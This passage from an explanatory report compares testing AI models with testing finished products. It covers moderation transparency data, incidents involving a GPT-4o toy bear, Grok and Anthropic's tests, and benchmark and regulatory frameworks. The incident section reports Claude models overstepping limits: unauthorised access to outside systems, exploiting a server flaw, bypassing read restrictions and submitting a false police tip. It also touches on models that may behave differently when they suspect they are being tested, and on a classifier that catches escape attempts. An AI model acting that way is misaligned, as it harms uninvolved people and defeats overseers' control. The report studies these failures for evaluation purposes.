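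Platforms must also send a record of each moderation decision to a public database, which should let researchers check the platforms' reports. Trujillo and colleagues collected 630 million of these records. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci had found a similar mismatch in 2025, before the common template. YouTube reported about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative under its rules for user content, but the database contained only 170,000.

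These reports describe the period before Meta's March announcement. Platforms filed a second round in August 2026, according to Checkstep's *User languages and the Digital Services Act*. But unless a platform reports results for language models and its older classifiers separately, readers can't tell from a change in its overall figures which of them improved.

### Evidence that could decide between the accounts

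To find out whether Meta's models moderate better than its reviewers, someone has to give both the same posts or assign review requests to them at random. Comparing their error rates on live cases isn't enough. If Meta gives the models the easy cases first, the reviewers' error rate will be higher simply because their cases are harder.

To measure missed violations, people who don't know what the system decided have to judge a large random sample of all posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15% to 0.16%, so 10,000 random posts would contain only about 15 examples. Estimating recall to within 5 percentage points takes up to 385 examples, or about 250,000 posts, for each language and type of violation. At one minute per post, that is more than 4,000 hours of work. Meta could reduce the work by sampling more heavily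 from posts that its models scored as borderline and giving those posts less weight in the estimate.

Meta would also need to publish how many users appeal, how many succeed and how long corrections take, again by language. A separate measure of violations left up would still be necessary. Outside bodies can supply some examples. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists posts that platforms left up among the disputes the Centre accepts, but these disputes come only from people who complain.

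Meta already has much of this information or could collect it. The Oversight Board's co-chairs asked the company to publish its test results and show how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones. They also offered to assess the systems independently (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). Outside assessors would need the sampled posts as well as the totals, because a change in how people label the posts can look like a change in moderation. For example, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better training and procedures for the reviewers who label the sample.

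Meta also plans to use AI to help measure prevalence. That would make larger samples affordable, but if similar models moderate the posts and label the sample, the labeling may miss the same violations as the moderation. People would still need to judge part of the sample without seeing the models' answers.

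## Incidents in products and tests connected to outside services

Platforms' published figures seldom explain why a particular decision went wrong. Reports on single incidents sometimes do, because someone has checked the logs or repeated the conversation afterwards. In three well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, a toy company built a talking bear on OpenAI's model, xAI changed the instructions given to its own model, and tests of Anthropic's models reached other people's websites and computers.

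### A teddy bear on a rented model

Kumma is a $99 teddy bear that talks with children. The Singapore company FoloToy sells it, and in November 2025 the bear ran on GPT-4o, according to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. The Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation, tested Kumma and three other AI toys for children aged 3 to 12.

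In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, which PIRG published that month, Murray, Cross and colleagues describe some of the toys' conversations as disturbing. Data Privacy and Security Insider quotes their findings that toys discussed sex in depth, suggested where a child could find matches or knives, and acted dismayed when the user had to leave. PIRG found that Kumma had very few guardrails, as Combs (2025) reports. It gave detailed instructions for lighting a match, and some of its sexual conversations lasted more than ten minutes.

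A test of GPT-4o alone would probably not have counted the advice about matches as a fault. Most people who ask a chatbot how to light a match are old enough to do it, and refusing would annoy them. The same answer is dangerous when a toy gives it to a four-year-old. As with the phishing email, the wording of the question doesn't show who is asking, so FoloToy's software has to supply the child's age or filter the answer. A benchmark of single questions would also miss problems that appear only after ten minutes of conversation.

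Michigan Public (2025) reported that OpenAI suspended FoloToy shortly after PIRG published its findings, and told NPR that FoloToy had violated its policies. FoloToy stopped selling its Kumma bear for a time and made changes after an internal safety audit. The bear was on sale again by December. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that PIRG retested it and found that it no longer taught children about sexual kinks or how to light matches.

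The suspension is a safeguard outside the model, of the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor recommended, but it came late. OpenAI supplied the model behind the bear's conversations, yet it acted only after a consumer group had bought the toy and talked to it. OpenAI's rules make toy companies responsible for following child protection law and getting parents' consent, which is reasonable, since FoloToy knows its customers and OpenAI mostly doesn't. But this kind of rule works only if the toy company, or someone acting for it, tests the finished bear.

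The retest is good news about the topics PIRG had already reported. It is weaker evidence about other topics, because a company that reads a critical report will naturally fix the examples in it. A few conversations without a fault are weak evidence in any case. If a bear failed in one conversation in ten, 20 conversations would still all go well about 12% of the time.

### New instructions for Grok

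xAI's chatbot Grok has an account on the social network X that replies to people's posts. On 8 July 2025 the account praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", which it said was independent of the underlying language model, according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

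The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and was active for 16 hours. It added instructions to Grok's prompt. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* quotes one in which xAI told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". In another, xAI told Grok to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its reply.

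If xAI's account is right, a benchmark of the model would have given the same score before, during and after the incident. A quick test of the whole system could also have missed the problem, because a bot that copies the tone of the post it is answering would respond politely to a tester's polite questions about football or the weather. The worst replies would come in threads where extremists were already talking. But copying tone can't be the full explanation, because some replies contained Nazi references that nobody had prompted, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

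The phrase "independent of the underlying language model" also seems too strong. The instructions didn't mention Hitler, and another model might have taken them as permission to be rude but still refused to praise him, just as GPT-4o and Claude responded very differently to the same checking instructions. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds at least partly like a complaint about the model. xAI also has an obvious reason to prefer to blame a stray piece of code.

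xAI had been through something similar that May, when Grok engaged in Holocaust denial. It blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised checks to prevent anyone from changing Grok's prompts without review. The July instructions came in through code that xAI later called deprecated, and perhaps its reviewers weren't looking there. In July a task force wrote to ask xAI how it had evaluated Grok before updates on 14 May and 4 July, and whether it had seen any warning signs. The questions are in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which Senator Hickenlooper's office published.

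After the incident, xAI paused Grok's public replies, removed the old code, rebuilt the system around the bot and published the new system prompt. Outsiders can now read the prompt and try it on other models, but they still can't see the rest of the software.

### Tests that reached real websites

Most of Anthropic's incidents happened during tests, outside customer use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. One outside partner built all the evaluations involved. The instructions described each exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products, as is standard in tests of hacking ability.

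In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately switched the connection on. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, again with the safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Live access was normal in the institute's cyber tests at the time, but the institute has since ended the practice.

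On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes further cases from evaluations and from its staff's use of Claude. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around limits on what it could read. Some of the websites involved belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged these cases much less serious than the earlier ones and described their real-world impact as minimal.

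The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. On 18 July it was doing an exercise that required it to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the form as though it might have information about a murder.

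The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later. So the victim's own spam filter prevented harm, and it might not have caught a more convincing tip. Police officials later met Anthropic's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The false tip doesn't fit this description well, at least going by the published facts, because nothing had blocked Claude from completing its task. The task itself allowed a harmful action, and Claude didn't recognise that the action was harmful.

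Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also cut off internet access for all its evaluations until it can guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a classifier that detects models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting online. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A detector for unexpected access might well not have flagged the false tip, because Claude was supposed to be on the web in that exercise.

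### Realistic tests and harmless tests

Picking real web pages at random is a good way to find pages that test designers would probably not think to imitate. Someone building a hundred imitation websites for agents to use would include shops, airlines and search pages, but probably not a form for tips about murders. Random selection found such a form, and the police received a false tip as a result.

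A simulated police site would have revealed the same mistake without bothering anyone, since Claude would presumably have pressed the button there too. Now that the incident is public, evaluators can add sensitive forms to their simulations, but that won't help them catch mistakes they haven't anticipated.

PIRG also tested Kumma live, using the actual toy bear and its connection to GPT-4o. This test raised no such difficulty because testers took the child's place and GPT-4o exists to answer requests. A live connection becomes a problem when the system being tested can affect people who never agreed to take part, which is much more likely with agents than with chatbots.

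Another weakness of simulations is that the model may notice them. A test can overstate the danger if the model believes nothing is real and attacks a computer it would otherwise leave alone, or understate it if the model suspects that its conduct is being graded and behaves unusually well. Anthropic examined this by editing the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. It reports that Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. In that case, at least, a simulation would have given an accurate warning of the model's behavior.

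A test with a live connection can still be unrealistic about the product. The UK institute's test used the real internet but removed the filters that the public would encounter in Fable 5, so it is a poor guide to how often the finished product would misbehave. Anthropic considers the conduct in its four earlier incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

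The company was right to cut off internet access during tests, having just discovered false tips and unauthorised access in its own records. This makes outsiders safer during the tests but may make them less safe after release, because customers' agents still use the real web. A failure that a simulation misses may first appear there, where perhaps nobody is reading the transcripts.

Partial access might prevent some of this. An evaluator could let an agent read live pages but hold back anything it tries to send until a person approves it. That would have stopped the false tip but not all the October cases, because Claude also read data it wasn't supposed to reach, and some websites treat just opening a link as a command. Approval also takes staff time, and making the agent wait an hour for each click changes the behaviour being tested.

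### What an incident can establish

One incident is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. It can also show what allowed the problem, whether that was a toy company's weak guardrails, an old piece of code or a misconfigured test. Evaluators can then test for that weakness directly.

Incidents are a bad guide to frequency, because the answer depends on what one divides by. Anthropic's reports allow three calculations for roughly the same kind of behaviour:

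| Where the cases came from | Cases | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first search, of cyber tests that might have had internet access | 3 | 141,000 transcripts | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search, of many kinds of test and training | 4 | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |
| UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 runs | About 1 in 5 |

The 1 in 120 million figure is so low partly because the search included a vast number of transcripts in which Claude had no internet access and could not have attacked anyone. The 1 in 5 figure is the only one here from repeated runs of one set-up, a single hacking exercise with the safeguards off. With only 43 runs, the true rate for that exercise could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. None of the three figures measures how often a customer's agent would do the same.

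The number of cases is uncertain too. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and the company found the fourth incident only in August, while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. In the wider search, software picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. Using Claude was probably the only practical way to read so many, but it may share the blind spots of the models it was checking.

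Counting published incidents by company would be even less informative. Grok failed in public, and PIRG chose which toys to buy. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for weeks without knowing what it was, and might never have found out if Anthropic hadn't told them. A company that searches its logs and publishes the results will appear to have more incidents than one that doesn't.

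Incidents can seldom be traced to a single cause. The false tip required a model willing to submit it, an exercise that sent the model to random pages, and a connection that let the form through. Changing any one of these would have prevented it. Anthropic is changing the training and has cut the connection, so an absence of further false tips won't by itself show whether the training worked. xAI both removed the old code and rebuilt the surrounding system, so it is similarly hard to tell which change worked.

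Researchers can separate the causes of an incident by replaying it with one part changed, as the vLLM engineer did with Kimi's failed tool calls. Anthropic has published the transcript it edited, so other researchers can try their own changes. To do the same for Kumma, researchers would have to put PIRG's questions to different combinations of the bear's old and new instructions, filters and model, which would require cooperation from both FoloToy and OpenAI.

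## What evaluators measure now, and procedures that combine both levels

PIRG found Kumma's faults because it tested the finished toy. Surveys of benchmarks, published research and product teams suggest that researchers mostly test models. Companies pay more attention to whole products, but they often can't work out what to fix when one does badly.

### What benchmarks score

Vishwarupe and colleagues audited 16 well-known benchmarks for qualities that matter when a person works with a model over several turns. Two trained coders read each benchmark's documentation and gave it 0, 1 or 2 points for each of eight qualities. A 2 meant that the benchmark explicitly measured the quality, and a 1 that it did so only partly or in passing. Their scores add up as follows:

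| Quality | Benchmarks with 1 or 2 points | Benchmarks with 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Handling unclear or incomplete requests | 6 | 1 |
| Letting the user steer how the model works | 1 | 0 |
| Helping the user check the answer | 0 | 0 |
| Keeping track of earlier turns | 7 | 4 |
| Building a shared understanding with the user | 6 | 2 |
| Sharing the work of correcting mistakes | 2 | 1 |
| Adapting to the particular user | 2 | 1 |
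| Realistic workflow and oversight | 11 | 1 |

Only 10 of the 128 scores were 2s, and nine of those went to four benchmarks designed around interaction. Even these four mostly measure different things. For example, one tests whether a model remembers a user's safety needs, and another tests whether it follows a company's rules while using tools.

The coders agreed on 120 of the 128 scores. That is less impressive than it sounds, because most scores were 0 and two careless coders would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

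κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The coders' observed agreement was about 0.94. The reported kappa of 0.87 implies a chance agreement of about 0.52, so they agreed much more often than they would have by chance.

The finding that no benchmark measures whether users get help with checking depends on one judgement call. One of the two coders wanted to give a point to HELM, a broad suite of tests, for its measures of explanation. They agreed on 0 because those measures serve researchers more than users. One partial score among 16 would hardly have changed the overall result.

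A test can use realistic data and still be unrealistic. Chatbot Arena, where people chat with models and vote for the better one, earned a point for each of four qualities. Arena-Hard reuses prompts from Chatbot Arena but earned only one point, because its builders dropped the conversations.

Vishwarupe and colleagues chose the 16 benchmarks for their relevance to the argument, not at random. One of them, JudgeBench, tests how well models grade other models' answers, so nobody would expect it to measure help for users. The set also leaves out coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench. The eight qualities come mainly from research on how people use computers, and Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that qualities drawn from another field would produce a different audit.

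### What researchers and companies test

*Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) sorts 134 academic sources and 27 industry tools, frameworks and platforms by what they evaluate.

| | Academic sources | Industry sources |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly the model | 89 (66%) | 4 (15%) |
| Mainly the system | 29 (22%) | 8 (30%) |
| Both | 16 (12%) | 15 (56%) |

The timing of tests differed too. Of the academic sources, 125 covered only testing before release, while 11 of the 27 industry sources covered continuous testing.

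The two columns are not fully comparable. An academic study usually reports tests that somebody ran, whereas an evaluation tool is software that can run many kinds of test. A tool that supports both levels presumably counts as "both" even if most of its customers use it for only one. The review also gives the same six counts for a different question, whether a source relies on overall scores, examines intermediate steps or does both. Two separate classifications are unlikely to match on all six counts. Perhaps the reviewers treated the two questions as one, or copied one set of counts by mistake. The general contrast between academia and industry is believable, but the 66% and 56% figures are less certain than they look.

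The figures are also old. Xia and colleagues ran their main search in June 2024 and added some later sources at their own discretion. Most of the agent benchmarks described above came out after that search.

According to the same review, 22 of the 27 industry sources describe using test results to improve the product. But product teams report difficulty doing this. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, in fields such as health care, law, education and content moderation. Seventeen of them had trouble turning test results into improvements. The difference may arise because a tool's documentation describes how teams are supposed to use it, while the interviews are closer to what teams do.

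Seventeen of the participants collected feedback from users, 15 consulted experts and 12 relied on "vibe checks", informal sessions in which a developer tries the product and judges whether it feels right. Some looked at leaderboards to choose a model, but none ran a large benchmark suite on the finished product. One called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for that purpose. The participant who worked on moderation reported F1 scores because colleagues found one number easier to follow than separate figures for precision and recall. However, F1 may fall by the same amount whether a forum starts missing threats or hiding jokes.

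Results were hard to act on for two main reasons. Some were too vague. One team believed a tester who said its chatbot seemed patronising, but didn't know whether to change the chatbot's instructions, persona or answer length. Other results were precise but had many possible causes. If a product that answers from documents scores 4.6 out of 10, the fault could be in the prompt, the search step, the model, its settings or some combination. Another participant asked colleagues whether they would withdraw a product that got a bad score, and nobody answered.

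Van der Maden and colleagues advise teams to change one thing at a time and record the effect. They also suggest writing down, for each part of the product, its most likely failure, how the team would notice it and what they could adjust. This is good advice for most faults, but not for one like the clash between the new host and the new link checker.

The study recruited people through professional networks, social media and conferences, so it probably attracted those already interested in evaluation and may have missed teams that don't test at all. It also relied on participants' descriptions of their own habits, without observing them at work. Nineteen interviews are enough to identify and explain a problem, but 17 of 19 can't be read as 89% of the industry. A larger survey at Microsoft, which van der Maden and colleagues cite, found a similar pattern. Teams there spent about 77% of their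 evaluation effort on manual testing, and only 36% had proper evaluation mechanisms.

### Testing a product step by step

Singapore AISI's July 2026 guide sets out a procedure that could help such teams. It grew out of discussions among government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Their group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), considers outside evaluators crucial if businesses and governments are to trust AI enough to adopt it.

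In a hypothetical example of these steps, a forum for football fans builds a moderation tool with an outside company's classifier and a rented language model. The classifier scores every comment. Comments it scores as harmless appear immediately, and the rest go to the language model, each with its thread and the forum's policy. Moderators review whatever the model flags.

The forum begins by listing what could go wrong. Singapore AISI recommends asking which risks the existing guardrails don't cover and what would happen if a guardrail failed. Here, the classifier could pass a threat as harmless, or the model could hide an obvious joke. A member could put hidden instructions to the model in a comment. The classifier could also fail to answer during a busy match, with the same result as the overloaded link checker.

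Next, the forum builds a private copy of its site for testing. Testers should reach the tool the way users do, with the same filters and stored history, so they submit test comments through the ordinary comment form, inside real threads. If they sent the comments straight to the language model, they would skip the classifier and not find out what it lets through.

The test data should match the tool's purpose, cover the important kinds of case and reflect how people write. The forum needs at least two sets of comments. A random sample of 1,000 recent comments will show how often the tool hides acceptable ones, but it may contain no threats. So the forum adds 300 threats, some direct and some written in slang or spread over two comments. It measures recall on the threats and the false positive rate on the random sample, and keeps the two scores separate. It also records how long comments wait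 for a moderator.

Evaluators can grade answers using human judgement, fixed rules or a second language model. Singapore AISI considers human judgement the most reliable option, but it is slow. Fixed rules can check simple facts, such as whether a flagged comment reached the queue. A second language model can grade less clear-cut cases, though it may share the first model's biases.

No universal pass mark exists for a product like this, so Singapore AISI suggests two substitutes. The first is to treat some failures as unacceptable whatever the overall score, which means the forum must fix and retest them. These might include any threat that names a person and a place and stays up without a human seeing it. The second, for less serious failures, is to compare the tool with its previous version, with similar products or with the forum's own moderators. This comparison is useful only if the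 baseline is good. If the moderators already hide one joke in five, a tool that matches them still hides too many.

Suppose the finished tool catches 270 of the 300 threats. The forum can't tell from this 90% recall what to fix, which is the difficulty van der Maden and colleagues found. The forum therefore tests each component, using its logs to count how many threats remained after each stage.

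| Stage | Threats received | Threats passed on or removed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside classifier | 300 | 279 | 93% |
| Language model | 279 | 273 | 98% |
| Moderators | 273 | 270 | 99% |

The forum would clearly gain more from improving the classifier than from finding a better language model. Even a perfect language model would raise the tool's recall only from 90% to 92%, because it would never receive the 21 threats that the classifier missed. If the classifier passed on every threat, recall would rise to about 97%, or slightly less if those 21 threats are also harder for the language model. The forum may not even need a new classifier. It can lower the score at which comments go to the language model, though it would then pay for the model to read more harmless comments.

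After launch, the system's behaviour can change as suppliers update their parts and members change how they write. Singapore AISI recommends keeping a set of tests to rerun and deciding in advance which results should trigger a review. The forum might rerun its 300 threats every week and investigate if recall falls by more than it normally varies between runs. It should also draw a fresh random sample every month, because tests containing last season's slang may not show how well the system handles current slang.

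These steps are sensible, but the guide gives no evidence on how many failures they prevent. It also leaves the size of the test to the evaluator, and a product with many parts can have more configurations than a small team can test.

### Reporting what a result covers

Two forums that both follow the procedure would still get results that nobody could compare, because each chose its own comments and pass marks. Singapore AISI lists shared reporting standards among the open problems. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an alignment profile, a form with six rows that set out what a result covers. An evaluator may mark a row "not measured".

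The form distinguishes four levels of claim: about the model as training left it, about its responses to fixed inputs, about how it behaves in a conversation, and about a product in use. It can be filled in for Gemini's result on the random Bluesky posts in ModerationBench:

| Row | Entry |
|---|---|
| Level of the claim | Responses to fixed inputs |
| Evidence about the model | F1 score of 0.60 on the random posts |
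| Evidence from interaction | Not measured |
| Scaffold | A prompt containing Bluesky's policy, without the thread |
| Deployment context | Public posts from 2025, with no live users, moderators or appeals |
| Scope of the claim | This model with this prompt, judging single Bluesky posts |

The third and fifth rows give reason to hesitate before concluding from "0.60 against 0.22" alone that Bluesky should replace its service.

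The form has no row for the host or for the versions of outside components, but it should, since the same weights can score differently on different hosts. A company could also write "not measured" in most rows and still advertise its product as safe. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this and expect reviewers to notice the contradiction. That may work for research papers, but not for advertisements, which have no reviewers.

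Their second proposal is fixed-scaffold testing, in which every model runs inside the same few scaffolds. The trial with 180 transcripts was a small version without users. In the full study they propose, each participant would use all four scaffolds, in an order that varies from person to person so that practice doesn't favour whichever comes last. The tasks would contain requirements that users don't state. For instance, someone planning a trip might need step-free access and forget to mention it.

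The study would measure whether the final plan met those hidden requirements and how many corrections the user made for each one the system made. If the user made six corrections and the system two, the ratio would be 3. A low ratio could mean that the system caught its own mistakes or that the user failed to notice them. The study would therefore also check whether users' confidence in the system matched how often it was right, and whether they could explain afterwards what it had done.

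A fixed scaffold may suit some models better than others, as the checking instructions suited Claude better than GPT-4o. A low score in a shared scaffold therefore doesn't show how well a model would do in one tuned for it. A buyer with time for tuning could use the shared test to choose two or three candidates and then try each in its own product.

### Programmes that test at more than one level

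The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried combining several kinds of test in a programme called ARIA. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The pilot had three scenarios (TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder) and three levels of testing. NIST uses model testing to confirm that an application can do what its maker claims, red teaming to try to make it misbehave, and field testing to see what happens in regular use.

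Suppose a meal planner has a user with a nut allergy. Model testing would check that the planner leaves out nuts when a prompt mentions the allergy. In red teaming, someone would try to talk it into a recipe with almonds. Of the three, only field testing would show whether people with allergies remember to mention them. Participants in the Oxford trial left out important symptoms, which suggests that many people wouldn't mention their allergies.

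Even "model testing" in NIST's ARIA programme is a test of a system in the sense used here, because organisations submitted whole applications. The programme adds attackers and ordinary users to a fixed test of the product, but it doesn't separate the model's contribution from the surrounding software's. A company deciding whether to change its model would still need component tests.

Professional assessors annotated the conversations, and the testers filled in questionnaires. The pilot combined both in "measurement trees", which summarise many small judgements as broader scores. NIST (2025) concludes that the three kinds of testing can together produce useful indicators of an application's wider characteristics, and that the trees hold great promise. The pilot's seven applications are enough to show that the procedure works in practice, but too few to show that a good score predicts fewer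 problems after release. Showing that would require following many products for months.

NIST also expects field testing to show who benefits or suffers from an application, and how often. An average could hide this, as in the invented example of a moderation model that did worse in less common languages. In September 2026, NIST published the programme's newest output, a planning manual for people who want to run ARIA-style evaluations. It sets out the components of such an evaluation, so other organisations can now try the method on their own products.

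AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, takes a simpler approach. Since its first full version in December 2024, it has sent chatbots a large set of prompts about 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, and graded each chatbot from "poor" to "excellent". It can grade either a bare model or a finished chatbot with its filters. A fixed set of prompts makes results easy to compare, but it leaves out the user and could easily have missed Kumma's faults.

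### Who has to test under European law

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility among the companies that supply and use AI. A "provider" develops a model or system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, and a "deployer" uses a system in its work. The forum would be both, because it built its tool and uses it.

| Role | Main duties related to testing | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
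| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and its tests; inform companies that build on it about its abilities and limits | Since August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission from August 2026 |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | Also evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and reduce serious risks | As above |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Test the system before release and monitor it afterwards | August 2026 in the original law |
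| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works | August 2026 in the original law |

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company that builds a hiring tool needs to check how the postponement affects it. The postponement matters less for the forum, because ordinary content moderation isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. For social networks, the reporting duties in the Digital Services Act matter more.

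The Act thus gives the model's developer and the product's builder separate jobs, much as McDermid and colleagues separate upstream from downstream safety. A developer can't leave the evaluation of a dangerous model to its customers, and a hiring company can't rely on the developer's benchmark scores to show that its own product is accurate. The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to specify, in a written agreement, the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The forum has no right to such an agreement, so it gets only the information and access it can negotiate.

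A voluntary Code of Practice calls for developers of general-purpose models to give further information to companies that build on their models, normally within 14 days of a request. It also calls for developers of models with systemic risk to test them with scaffolds and tools like those they expect products to use. This makes the model test more like real use, but a developer can prepare only for products it knows about or can imagine.

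### When a company can't test its suppliers

Knowing a component's limits is useful, but an evaluator may still be unable to test the component. If the forum bought its moderation tool as one closed product, it could still find that 30 of its 300 threats stayed up, but it couldn't fill in the table of stages because the seller would hold the logs.

Xia and colleagues describe an assistant for tax professionals in Australia. The team controlled most of the product but reached its language model through a company's API, so it evaluated the assistant as a whole rather than the model alone. It could still test the step that searched tax documents, and fix that step when it returned repetitive or irrelevant material. If the model had misread a correct document, the team could have changed the prompt or switched models, but it could not have changed the model itself.

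Specialist evaluators have trouble too. They often get limited access to a model, limited information about it and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. A small customer is unlikely to get better terms than these specialists.

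Access for specialists is improving. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, although questions remain about the science and the evaluators' independence. Leading companies have now promised evaluators access, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure the results are useful.

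In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing what a test measured with the exact claim its result is supposed to support. Their example is GPQA, a test of graduate-level science that people often cite to support inflated claims about how well AI can reason. The benchmark may be sound. A high score shows that a model can answer hard multiple-choice science questions, but much of what people call reasoning involves something else.

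*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) makes the same point with an example from biology. Researchers might find less of a protein in treated cells and claim that the treatment suppresses its production. But the cells might be making as much as before and breaking it down faster. Better access to the cells wouldn't show which explanation is right if the researchers still measured only the amount of protein.

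The forum could make a similar mistake with full access to its supplier. Suppose the classifier's maker opens its logs for a week in July, and the forum tests 500 English comments and finds that the classifier passes on 98% of the threats. The forum would claim too much if it then announced that the tool protects all its members. The test covered only the classifier, not the language model or the moderators, and only English comments, though some members write in Polish. It also took place during a quiet week, before the season started.

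It may not support even that claim for long. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, argue that AI governance should rest on continuing evaluation grounded in law, because static benchmarks and short tests reveal little about real-world performance. The forum could arrange some of this evaluation through a contract requiring the classifier's maker to announce every update and keep the old version running for another month. The forum could then send the same match-day comments through both versions.
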